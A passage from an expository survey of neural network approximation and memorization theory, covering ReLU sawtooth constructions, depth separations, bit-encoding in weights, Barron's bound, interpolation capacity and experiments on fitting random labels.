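### Smooth functions and the sawtooth

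Classes of smoother functions are smaller. If all derivatives up to order $s$ must stay below 1, a bump of width $w$ can be only about $w^s$ high. Bumps of height $\varepsilon$ must therefore be about $\varepsilon^{1/s}$ wide, and about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ of them fit into the cube. The metric entropy also grows at this rate, by a theorem that Siegel credits to Birman and Solomyak. So with a limited number of bits per weight, the best possible rate in the number of parameters is about $P^{-s/d}$.

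Yarotsky showed that ReLU networks can benefit from the smoothness of a target function, even though they compute only piecewise linear functions. The proof starts with a small network that approximates $x^2$. Let $g$ be a single tooth, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of $[0,1]$ and falls back to 0 on the second. Two neurons compute it, since $g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ on this interval. Each further application of $g$ doubles the number of teeth, so the $j$-fold composition $g_j$ is a sawtooth with $2^{j-1}$ teeth.

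Now let $f_m$ be the function that joins the points of the graph of $x^2$ at $0, 2^{-m}, 2 \cdot 2^{-m}, \dots, 1$ with straight lines. Going from $f_{j-1}$ to $f_j$ adds a new point in the middle of each interval. Because $x^2$ has the same curvature everywhere, each midpoint drops by the same amount, $4^{-j}$, and the correction is a sawtooth. Starting from $f_0(x) = x$, this gives

$$f_m(x) = x - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g_j(x)}{4^j}, \qquad \max_{0 \le x \le 1} |f_m(x) - x^2| = 2^{-2m-2}.$$

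Each layer uses three neurons to apply $g$ once more and update the running total. Ten layers, or 30 neurons, reduce the error to $2^{-22}$, about 0.00000024. On an interval of length $\ell$, any straight line differs from $x^2$ by at least $\ell^2/8$ at some point, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 724 neurons for the same error.

A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, because $xy = \tfrac12\big((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\big)$, and therefore polynomials. Yarotsky places a grid with $N+1$ points per side on the cube and approximates the target near each grid point with its Taylor polynomial of degree $s-1$. The network multiplies each polynomial by a bump that vanishes away from its grid point, and sums the results. The bumps add up to 1 everywhere, and the error is of order $N^{-s}$. The network has depth of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}\log(1/\varepsilon)$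 weights. Only the Taylor coefficients depend on the target, so one architecture is near-universal for the class. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, point out that the logarithm in the number of weights disappears if the network evaluates one polynomial with the right coefficients instead of a separate polynomial at every grid point. The sawtooth remains a standard tool, and Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) build their account of ReLU regression on it in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*.

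The exponent can be a misleading guide to network size. For $d = 10$ inputs, $s = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ is only 10, but Yarotsky's construction uses $7^{10}$ grid points with 92,378 Taylor coefficients at each, or about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ coefficients in total. A more efficient construction might need fewer, but we can't determine that from the rate alone.

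### What depth adds

The sawtooth comes from work by Telgarsky in 2015 and 2016, who used it to prove that some functions are cheap for deep networks and extremely expensive for shallow ones. The argument counts straight pieces. Take a ReLU network with one input, $D$ hidden layers and width $w$. A weighted sum of $w$ functions with $k$ pieces each has at most $wk$ pieces, and a ReLU can split each piece in two. Repeating this through the layers shows that the output has at most $(2w)^D$ pieces. The sawtooth $g_j$ alternates between 0 and 1 at $2^j + 1$ points, so any function that stays within less than $1/2$ of it must cross the level $1/2$ at least $2^j$ times. Each straight piece crosses at most once. Therefore

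$$(2w)^D \ge 2^j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \ge 2^{j/D - 1}.$$

A network with 100 layers of two neurons computes $g_{100}$ exactly. A network with four layers needs a width of at least $2^{24}$, about 17 million, to get within $1/2$ of it. However, $g_{100}$ has slopes of $2^{100}$, and few applications require such a function. For $g_{20}$, which still has about a million pieces, the lower bound on the width of a four-layer network is 16.

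In 2016, Eldan and Shamir found a separation that comes from the number of inputs, $d$, instead. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Eldan and Shamir constructed functions that a network with two hidden layers computes with width polynomial in $d$, while a network with one hidden layer needs width exponential in $d$ even to approximate them.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they need depth to approximate smooth classes efficiently. Yarotsky proves that a ReLU network with $D$ hidden layers needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-1/(2D)}$ neurons to approximate any given curved function with a continuous second derivative to within $\varepsilon$. If $s > 2Dd$, this is more than the $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ weights that would suffice at the rate $P^{-s/d}$, so a ReLU network of fixed depth cannot achieve that rate for very smooth classes.

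Smooth activation functions remove this restriction. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks with activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, reach the rate $P^{-s/d}$ for every $s$ at constant depth. The networks have depth 6 or 7, depending on the norm and counting the output layer. The three-neuron approximation of $x^2$ by exponentials, described earlier, makes this plausible. Shrinking the step $h$ makes that approximation more accurate without adding neurons, whereas a ReLU network needs more linear pieces to improve its accuracy.

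The drawback is larger weights. Mhaskar had already reached the rate with a single hidden layer in 1996 but, as Liu and colleagues note, did not control the size of the weights. Their own bound on the weights is a power of $1/\varepsilon$. For $d = s = 10$ the power is 15, which adds only about 50 bits per weight for each tenfold improvement in accuracy.

### Packing more into each weight

The counting bound constrains the product $bP$, so a network can have fewer weights $P$ if each one carries more bits $b$. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) shows how a ReLU network can use the extra bits.

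The network first interpolates a Lipschitz target on a coarse grid with about $P$ cells, then corrects the interpolation on a much finer grid within each cell. If we round the corrections to multiples of a suitable step, neighbouring corrections differ by $-1$, 0 or 1 steps, so a string of ternary digits describes all the corrections in a cell. The network stores the string as a single weight, such as 0.2101 in base 3. To read the digits, a layer multiplies this number by 3, which gives 2.101, splits off the integer part 2 as the first digit, and passes 0.101 to the next layer. Steep ReLU ramps compute the integer part, and their slopes must exceed about $3^q$ to read $q$ digits.

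Reading $P$ digits takes about $P$ layers. Such a network has about $P$ weights with about $P$ digits each, so it needs about $P^2$ bits in total. Setting $P^2 = \varepsilon^{-d/s}$ gives an error of $\varepsilon = P^{-2s/d}$, which has twice the exponent of the earlier rate. In the example with ten inputs and $8.2 \times 10^{14}$ bits, ignoring constants, 29 million weights would be enough instead of 26 trillion, but each would need 29 million bits.

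ReLU networks can't go beyond this rate, even with unlimited precision, because Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a network with $P$ weights is at most of order $P^2$. The VC dimension is the largest number of points at which a network can produce every pattern of positive and negative outputs. A network that approximates every pattern of pyramids with error below their height must produce every pattern of signs at the $K^d$ centres, so $K^d$ is also at most of order $P^2$.

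Yarotsky's 2018 construction covers Lipschitz functions and rougher ones. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended it to every $s$, and found that plain fully connected networks of width $2d + 10$ come within a logarithmic factor of the best rate at any smoothness. Siegel extended the result to errors in $L^p$ norms and to functions whose derivatives are large in places but bounded on average. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) summarises the optimal error for width $W$ and depth $D$ as about $(WD)^{-2s/d}$, up to logarithms. The network has $P \approx W^2D$ weights, so this formula gives both rates, $P^{-2s/d}$ from adding layers at fixed width and only $P^{-s/d}$ from widening a network of fixed, sufficient depth.

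A network's connections can also encode information about the target function. Yarotsky's 2016 paper shows that letting the architecture change with the target reduces the number of weights by a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for Lipschitz functions of one input. The network contains a small library of shapes, and its connections determine which one is used on each interval.

### Why the weights must jump

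Rounding makes the stored digits depend discontinuously on the target. Two almost identical targets on either side of a rounding threshold can differ in the first digit, and then the weights differ by about 1/3.

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that no way of encoding the target in $P$ weights can achieve a better rate than $P^{-s/d}$ if the weights depend continuously on the target. For the pyramids, this follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. If $P + 1$ pyramids have heights between $-h$ and $h$, with at least one at $\pm h$, the possible lists of heights form the surface of a cube in $P + 1$ dimensions, which is topologically a sphere. A continuous rule that assigns $P$ weights to each list maps this sphere into $P$-dimensional space, so by the theorem it assigns the same weights to some pair of opposite points. These points correspond to functions $f$ and $-f$, and the network's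 error on at least one of them must be at least $h$.

With one input, $L = 6.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any continuous rule needs at least 31 weights. The staircase with midpoint values uses 32 weights that vary with the target. With ten inputs, a continuous rule needs at least $31^{10}$ weights, no matter how many bits each weight has.

*Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) proved that letting the weights jump as the target function changes gains at least a logarithmic factor, even for deep networks of fixed width and one input. The later construction increased this gain, improving the rate from $P^{-1}$ to $P^{-2}$. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, describe ReLU families as space-filling, like a curve that has only one parameter but winds through a square and passes close to every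 point. Points that are close together in the square may be far apart along the curve, which is why they expect numerical methods to have trouble finding good weights.

### Networks of fixed size

If one weight can hold unlimited information, the number of neurons need not grow at all. The simplest example has one input and an artificial activation function $\sigma$. The polynomials with rational coefficients are countable, so we can list them as $u_1, u_2, u_3, \dots$. We define $\sigma$ to reproduce $u_k$ on the interval from $2k$ to $2k + 1$, and join the pieces with straight lines. The single neuron $\sigma(x + 2k)$ then equals $u_k(x)$ for $x$ in $[0,1]$, so its bias $2k$ determines which polynomial it computes. By Weierstrass's theorem, some polynomial in the list is as close as we like to any given continuous function on $[0,1]$, so one neuron can approximate every such function to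 any accuracy.

For $d$ inputs, Kolmogorov's superposition theorem writes every continuous function on the cube as

$$f(x) = \sum_{q=0}^{2d} \Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d} \varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big),$$

where all the functions on the right have one input. Replacing each of them with one neuron of this kind takes $(2d+1)(d+1)$ neurons, or 231 for ten inputs. Maiorov and Pinkus did better in 1999. As Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk report, they found a smooth, strictly increasing activation function for which $9d + 3$ neurons are enough, 93 for ten inputs.

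Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk achieve part of the same gain with less exotic activations. They combine ReLU with a periodic activation such as the sine, which can look up a stored digit much faster than reading digits layer by layer. The error falls like $e^{-c\sqrt{P}}$ for some constant $c > 0$, and only one weight in the network depends on the target. That weight must hold about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. They regard the result as purely theoretical and do not expect anyone to be able to build such a network.

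### What finite precision takes away

With $b$ bits per weight, a network of fixed size computes finitely many functions, so its error on a Lipschitz class cannot go below some positive floor. Suppose a network has ten inputs and 1,000 weights of 32 bits. Its 32,000 bits are fewer than $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, so for some function in the class the error is at least $L/6$, whatever the activation function. A constant already achieves $L/2$. (This is a limit on what the weights can hold, and a trained model may store much less.)

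Single-precision floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits, and each of the constructions above runs into this limit in its own way:

- A weight holds about 15 ternary digits, so a network that reads one digit per layer runs out after about 15 layers.
- The neuron $\sigma(x + 2k)$ loses its input as the address grows. Once $2k$ reaches $2^{20}$, about a million, the sum $x + 2k$ records $x$ only to the nearest eighth. The Lipschitz class with 31 bits needs addresses up to about two billion.
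- In the three-neuron approximation of $x^2$, rounding the two exponentials can shift their sum by about $10^{-7}$, and the output weights multiply this by $1/h^2$. Together with the error of about $h^2/12$ from the formula itself, the total is smallest near $h = 0.03$, at about 0.0002. Making $h$ smaller then makes the approximation worse.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk cite results by Petersen and Voigtlaender that ReLU networks can achieve the slower rate, $P^{-s/d}$, but nothing faster, when each weight has a number of bits proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of bits still grows as the error shrinks, but slowly.

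Those results assume rounded weights and exact arithmetic. A floating-point network also rounds after every operation, which can add functions to those the network can compute, as well as remove some. In single precision, adding $2^{23}$ to a number between 0 and 1 rounds it to a whole number, and subtracting $2^{23}$ then leaves 0 or 1. A network with the activation $\sigma(z) = z$, which computes only affine functions in exact arithmetic, can therefore compute a step function. The theorem of Leshno and colleagues about polynomial activations thus does not carry over to floating-point networks as it stands, but the counting bound still holds because each setting of the bits gives only one function.

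### Smaller classes and Barron's bound

All these constructions redistribute the bits without reducing their total number. Using fewer bits requires a smaller class of functions. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) gives the best-known example of such a class.

Suppose the target is an average of infinitely many neurons. More precisely, suppose there is a probability distribution over weights $w$, biases $b$ and signs $\pm 1$ such that

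$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pm B\,\sigma(w \cdot x + b)\big],$$

with $|\sigma| \le 1$. Draw $m$ neurons independently from this distribution and let $f_m$ be the average of their outputs. At each $x$, the expected value of $f_m(x)$ is $f(x)$, and its variance is at most $B^2/m$. Averaging over $x$ shows that the mean squared error, averaged over all possible draws, is also at most $B^2/m$. At least one draw must be as good as the average. So there exists a network with $m$ neurons and

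$$\text{root-mean-square error} \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The number of inputs does not appear. With $B = 1$, 100 neurons give an error of 0.1.

The smallest possible $B$ is a version of the Barron norm. Barron bounded it using the Fourier transform $\hat f$, which splits the target into waves of different frequencies $\omega$. A wave varies in only one direction, and on a ball of radius $r$ a staircase can follow it with steps whose heights add up to at most $2r|\omega|$ times its amplitude. Adding up the waves gives, apart from a constant term,

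$$B \le 2rC_f, \qquad C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

This works only if the neurons adapt to the target. Barron shows that if we fix $m$ basis functions in advance and adjust only their coefficients, the worst error over functions with $C_f \le C$ is at least of order $(C/d)\,m^{-1/d}$. The proof takes $2m$ mutually perpendicular waves of unit length. The squared lengths of their projections onto the $m$-dimensional space of approximations add up to at most $m$, so at least one wave has a projection of squared length at most $1/2$. Any approximation therefore misses at least half of that wave's squared length. In high dimension, there are so many waves of moderate frequency that $m$ fixed basis functions cannot approximate them all well. With ten inputs, halving the error in these bounds takes four times as many neurons but 1,024 times as many fixed basis functions.

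Later work improved the exponent slightly. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Makovoz reached $m^{-1/2-1/(2d)}$ in 1996, and Welper (2026) quotes $m^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$ for ReLU in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*. With ten inputs ($d = 10$), these rates are $m^{-0.55}$ and $m^{-0.65}$, but with 1,000 inputs both are barely faster than $m^{-1/2}$.

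The dimension $d$ can still matter, because the norm $C_f$ can depend on it. For the Gaussian $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, Barron finds $C_f \le \sqrt d$, so on the unit ball with ten inputs, 4,000 neurons guarantee an error of at most 0.1. For other functions of the distance from the origin, $C_f$ typically grows exponentially with $d$. If $2rC_f$ is 1,000, the same guarantee takes 100 million neurons. Giving the network the squares of the inputs as well can fix this growth, because such a function then varies in only one direction.

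A counting argument shows that most rough functions have large norms. A network with $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ neurons approximates any function with norm $B$ to within $\varepsilon$, so about $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ bits are enough to describe the approximation, for fixed $d$ and up to logarithms. Distinguishing patterns of $K^d$ pyramids with heights of order $1/K$ takes about $K^d$ bits and an error $\varepsilon$ of order $1/K$. Most of these patterns must therefore have a norm of at least about $K^{d/2-1}$, which is $K^4$ for ten inputs.

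The sampling argument also assumes that we know which distribution to draw the neurons from, and the right distribution depends on the target. Welper gives an example with one input, the function $|x - \tfrac12|^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 1 and 1.5. A network of neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - w)$ bends at the points $w$, and the target's second derivative determines how much it should bend at each point. This derivative is infinite at $1/2$, but its integral over the interval is finite, so the best distribution, which places many bends near $1/2$, gives the usual $m^{-1/2}$ rate. If we spread the bends uniformly instead, the variance of a single neuron's contribution is infinite and the argument gives no rate.

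## When can a network fit any finite set of data?

Fitting data is much easier than approximating a class of functions on a whole domain, because it constrains the network at only $n$ points. Specifying one of ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits, however many pixels the images have, whereas covering the Lipschitz functions of ten inputs in the earlier example took $8.2 \times 10^{14}$ bits.

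The number of inputs matters so little here because any finite set of points can be projected onto a suitable line while staying distinct. Fitting data with many inputs therefore reduces to fitting data with one input. This reduction does not work for approximation on a cube, because projecting a cube onto a line sends all the points in a slice to the same point.

### Three points and a triangular system

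Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use this reduction to prove that a ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any real labels on any $n$ distinct points with $d$ inputs. Their network is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot x - b_j),$$

with $d$ weights in the shared direction $a$, $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$.

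Take the points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ with labels $2$, $-1$ and $0.5$. The direction $a = (1,2)$ sends them to three different numbers, 1, 2 and 3. The direction $a = (1,1)$ would not work, because it sends the first two points to the same number. In general, a direction fails only if it is perpendicular to the difference between two of the points, so almost every direction works.

Next, put one threshold just before each projected point, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first neuron is active at all three points, the second at the last two, and the third only at the last. The equations for the output weights are therefore triangular:

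$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives $w_1 = 4$, the second then gives $w_2 = -14$, and the third gives $w_3 = 23$. Each new neuron corrects the output at its own point without changing it at earlier points. The diagonal entries are positive for any data set, so the system always has a solution.

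The labels lie between $-1$ and $2$, but this network reaches 4 and $-6$ between the data points. With the thresholds moved to 0, 1 and 2, the output weights become 2, $-5$ and 4.5, and the network joins the data points with straight lines. Both networks fit the data exactly, but which kind of fit one gets is a separate question.

The count of $2n + d$ weights requires all the neurons to share one direction. For 50,000 images with 2,352 numbers each, this is 102,352 weights, whereas an ordinary hidden layer of 50,000 neurons has about 118 million. Adding a single-neuron first layer to compute the projection reduces an ordinary network to $3n + d + 2$ weights, or 152,354.

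### Using all the inputs

Projecting onto one line ignores the other dimensions. In 1988 Baum showed that $\lceil n/d \rceil$ threshold neurons can fit any binary labels if the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues observe in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) that four times as many ReLU neurons can fit any real-valued labels.

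To see how four neurons can handle $d$ points, let $h$ be an affine function that is zero on those points and on no others in the data set, and let $g$ be an affine function that takes the required labels on them. For small positive $c$ and a much smaller $\delta$, consider

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h + c + \delta g) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h + c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h - c + \delta g) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h - c)}{\delta}.$$

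Where $h = 0$, the first two terms contribute $g$ and the last two contribute nothing. At every other data point, the four terms sum to zero. The network can therefore fit the labels of each group of $d$ points without changing its output at the others. If the 50,000 images were in general position, 88 neurons would be enough. The drawback is the division by $\delta$, and Bubeck and colleagues show that constructions of this kind use far larger weights than necessary.

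Without biases, however, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can fail to fit a finite data set, however wide it is. *Over-parametrized neural networks as under-determined linear systems* (Benson, Damle and Townsend, 2020) gives an example with the eight corners of a cube, $(\pm1, \pm1, \pm1)/\sqrt3$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, the difference $f(x) - f(-x)$ is linear in $x$ for every such network $f$. The corners with signs $(+,+,+)$, $(+,-,-)$, $(-,+,-)$ and $(-,-,+)$ add up to zero, so the differences at these corners do too. No such network can therefore output 1 at one corner and 0 at the other seven, because the differences would then add up to 1 or $-1$.

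### Randomly labelled images

These constructions compute the weights from the data by solving equations. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could also fit arbitrary labels. They took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. The images then contained no information about the labels, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them.

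Without explicit regularisation, a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives. The same network trained on the true labels, again without explicit regularisation, got 85.75% of the test images right. Training on random labels required no change to the settings and took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and did so sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images are further apart. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

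It was no surprise that the network had enough weights to fit the labels, since its 1.6 million 32-bit weights hold about 53 million bits and the labels only 166,000. But the experiment challenged the usual explanations of why networks perform well on new data. One explanation was that the family of functions is too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of this, is how well a family can match random $\pm1$ labels on the training inputs, on average. If a network fits random labels perfectly, the measure takes its maximum value and the resulting bound on test error is useless. The architecture, the optimiser and the number of examples were also the same in both runs, so they could not by themselves explain why only one run generalised. Regularisation did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception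 still fitted them completely, although another network, AlexNet, failed to converge.

*Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) reviews two follow-ups that refined this finding. Arpit and colleagues argued in 2017 that capacity depends on the data set, and in 2018 Sablayrolles and colleagues increased the number of randomly labelled images until training accuracy dropped. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation of why networks generalise. The puzzle may not be specific to neural networks. Wilson pointed out in 2025 that such behaviour also arises in simpler models (cited in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026).

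### Which activation functions can interpolate

Constantinescu and Popescu (2024) prove in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* that for any data set with distinct inputs, some feedforward network interpolates it, provided the activation function is locally integrable and not affine. A function is locally integrable if its absolute value has a finite integral over every bounded interval, so the activation function may have jumps. Affine functions are excluded because a network built from them is itself affine, and an affine function of one variable cannot pass through three points that do not lie on a line.

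If the activation function $\sigma$ is not a polynomial of degree $n-2$ or less, one hidden layer of $n$ neurons is enough. The proof projects the inputs to distinct numbers $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and looks for neurons whose outputs at these numbers form an invertible matrix. Suppose no choice of neurons works. Then there are coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_n$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\sigma(a t_i - b) = 0 \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

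For smooth $\sigma$, differentiating with respect to $a$, as in the density proof of Leshno and colleagues, gives $\sum c_i t_i^k = 0$ for each $k$ up to $n-1$, because no derivative of $\sigma$ up to that order is zero everywhere. So $\sum c_i\,p(t_i) = 0$ for every polynomial $p$ of degree at most $n-1$. One of these polynomials equals 1 at $t_1$ and 0 at the other points, which forces $c_1 = 0$. The other coefficients are zero for the same reason, which contradicts the assumption. Averaging again extends the argument to activation functions with corners or jumps.

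Networks with polynomial activation functions need depth to fit arbitrarily large datasets. The earlier layer of a million neurons with $\sigma(z) = z^2$ has about three million weights, but it cannot fit arbitrary labels at four points because its output is a polynomial of degree at most 2. Having more weights than examples is therefore not enough for interpolation. Four such layers can produce polynomials of degree 16, which is enough to fit any labels at ten points.

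### The set of interpolating weights

Fitting $n$ examples with $P$ weights means solving $n$ equations in $P$ unknowns. If each equation removes one dimension, a set of dimension $P - n$ remains. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved this for networks with smooth activation functions. After an arbitrarily small change to the labels, if one is needed, the weights that fit the data exactly form a smooth manifold of dimension $P - n$, provided any such weights exist. The interpolation theorem of Constantinescu and Popescu guarantees that they exist for suitable architectures. A network with several outputs has one equation per output for each example. A smooth network with 1,649,402 weights that fits ten target numbers for each of 50,000 images must satisfy 500,000 equations, so its manifold would have dimension 1,149,402.

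The smallest example is a network with two weights that computes $f(x) = uvx$. Fitting the data point $x = 1$, $y = 1$ requires $uv = 1$, which is a hyperbola, a smooth curve of dimension $2 - 1 = 1$. If the label is 0, the condition becomes $uv = 0$, and the solutions form a cross, which is not a manifold at the origin. Any small change to the label turns the cross into a hyperbola. Cooper's proof uses Sard's theorem to show that such exceptional labels have measure zero.

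The loss for the label 1 is $(uv - 1)^2$. It is zero all along the hyperbola and rises on either side. At $(1,1)$, its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, has one positive eigenvalue, 4, and one zero eigenvalue. More generally, for a sum of squared errors, the Hessian at an interpolating point is

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_\theta(x_i)\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i)^{\mathsf T},$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. If the $n$ gradients are linearly independent, it has $n$ positive eigenvalues and $P - n$ zeros. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows that the directions without curvature are then exactly those along the manifold. The bottom of the loss surface is thus a flat valley floor with walls that rise in only $n$ directions, rather than a collection of separate pits.

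The independence condition fails at some interpolating points of a shallow network, so the eigenvalue count does not hold at all of them, although Constantinescu and Popescu state that it does. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) mentions the case where all labels equal the same number $c$. Setting the output bias to $c$ and all the other weights to zero then interpolates the data. Every example has the same gradient there, so the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue instead of $n$.

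A loss with a flat valley floor need not be convex. In the two-weight example, the loss is zero at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but 1 at the point halfway between them. The theorem also doesn't describe the surface away from the valley. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) notes that finite networks can have bad local minima, although the landscape becomes simpler as the networks grow.

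Araya and colleagues study how likely a random plane in weight space is to meet the solution set. They define the set's intrinsic dimension as the smallest plane dimension for which this probability is one. It equals the number of independent equations if the set is flat, but can be larger if the set is curved. One equation defines the hyperbola, but a random line has a positive probability of missing it, as the line $u + v = 1$ does, so the hyperbola's intrinsic dimension is 2.

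Some movements along the valley leave the function unchanged, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with ten inputs, 100 neurons and 1,201 weights typically has about 700 flat directions when it fits 500 examples. Rescaling accounts for only 100 of these, one per neuron. Moving along the others generally changes the network's output on inputs outside the data.

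### Storing many labels in one weight

A ReLU network needs at least $n$ weights to fit arbitrary real labels at $n$ points. If it has $P$ weights, its outputs at those points are piecewise polynomial functions of the weights, so the set of achievable output lists has dimension at most $P$ and cannot fill $n$-dimensional space if $P < n$. The construction with $2n + d$ weights is therefore within about a factor of two of the minimum when $d$ is small compared with $n$.

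Far fewer weights can be enough if the number of possible labels is limited. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) fit $n$ points using $\sqrt n$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, if the points lie in a bounded region and are not too close together. Like Yarotsky's construction for Lipschitz functions, theirs stores a string of digits in one weight and reads it layer by layer. But the points can be anywhere within these limits, so the network must store their positions as well as their labels.

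The network first projects the points onto a line and stretches it until neighbours are at least 2 apart, so that each point has its own whole number. It then splits the line into about $\sqrt n$ intervals with about $\sqrt n$ points each, and stores two long numbers for each interval, one for the positions and one for the labels. Suppose an interval contains points near 3, 6 and 9 with labels 1, 0 and 1. In binary, its two numbers are 0011 0110 1001 for the positions and 101 for the labels. Given an input that projects to 6.4, the network looks up both numbers for this interval and reads the positions in order. The first, 3, doesn't match, but the second, 6, does, so the network returns the second label, 0.

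The network needs only twelve neurons per layer. Storing the strings takes a number of weights proportional to the number of intervals, and reading them takes a number of layers proportional to the number of points in each interval. With $n$ points in $g$ intervals, the total number of weights is roughly proportional to $g + n/g$, which is smallest at $g = \sqrt n$.

No ReLU network can do substantially better, because Goldberg and Jerrum's bound on the VC dimension implies that $P$ must be at least of order $\sqrt n$ to fit every assignment of two labels to $n$ points. A shallower network with $L$ layers needs more weights, about $n/L$. In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) extend the construction to adjustable widths and find that the product of width and depth must be about $\sqrt n$ for suitably separated points,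 again up to logarithms.

The weights become very long. Since $n$ binary labels take $n$ bits, the counting bound for $P$ weights of $b$ bits is $bP \ge n$, so a network with $\sqrt n$ weights needs at least $\sqrt n$ bits per weight. For a million points with ten inputs, in the unit ball and at least 0.01 apart, the formula of Vardi and colleagues gives 53 bits for each position. An interval with 1,000 points then needs a 53,000-bit number for the positions and a 1,000-bit number for the labels. Vardi and colleagues also show that $n/b$ weights of $b$ bits are enough, up to logarithmic factors, when $b$ is at most about $\sqrt n$. With 32-bit weights, the counting bound requires at least 31,250 weights for a million binary labels, whereas $\sqrt n$ is 1,000.

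The separation between points is also essential. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that if points may be exponentially close together, a ReLU network needs at least $n/6$ weights to fit $n$ points, even with only two labels. The proof places $n/2$ pairs of neighbouring points on a fine grid of $T$ positions and labels the two points in each pair with opposite signs. Up to factors independent of $T$, there are $T^{n/2}$ such placements. A given network can change sign only a limited number of times, so each sign pattern it produces on the grid fits a number of placements that does not grow with $T$. Since $P$ weights produce at most about $T^P$ patterns, $P$ must grow in proportion to $n$.

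All these results require one architecture that can fit even the worst possible labels. A particular data set may need a far smaller network. For example, a single threshold neuron can separate two classes that lie on opposite sides of a plane, however many points there are. Dirksen and colleagues bound the size of a convolutional network by the number of balls needed to cover the two classes. The balls must be small near the boundary between the classes but can be large far from it. Their networks give the same output when an image is shifted, so shifted copies need no extra capacity, but no choice of weights can give them different labels.

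## How much data do trained networks fit in practice?

Training can fail to fit data that the same architecture would fit with better weights, so we cannot infer how much a trained network fits from the theoretical capacities in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network with 33 weights per image can be trained to memorise random labels, but they did not show how many more images it could have fitted.

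### Finding the limit

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measure effective model complexity, which Nakkiran and colleagues had introduced a few years earlier. It is the size of the largest training set that a given network and training procedure fit perfectly. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues first train a network on a small random sample. If it reaches 100% training accuracy, they reset the weights to new random values and train again on a larger sample, repeating this until the network fails. After a failure, they try three more random seeds. Accepting 98% accuracy instead of 100% made no significant difference.

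A network can also fail simply because training stopped too soon, so every run had to pass three checks:

- The gradient of the loss over all the training samples must be close to zero. The threshold differs between types of network, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues set it by hand after looking at small training sets that each type clearly fits.
- The average loss must have stopped falling for ten epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.
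- The Hessian must have no eigenvalue below $-0.01$. A clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so the run has stalled at a saddle point.

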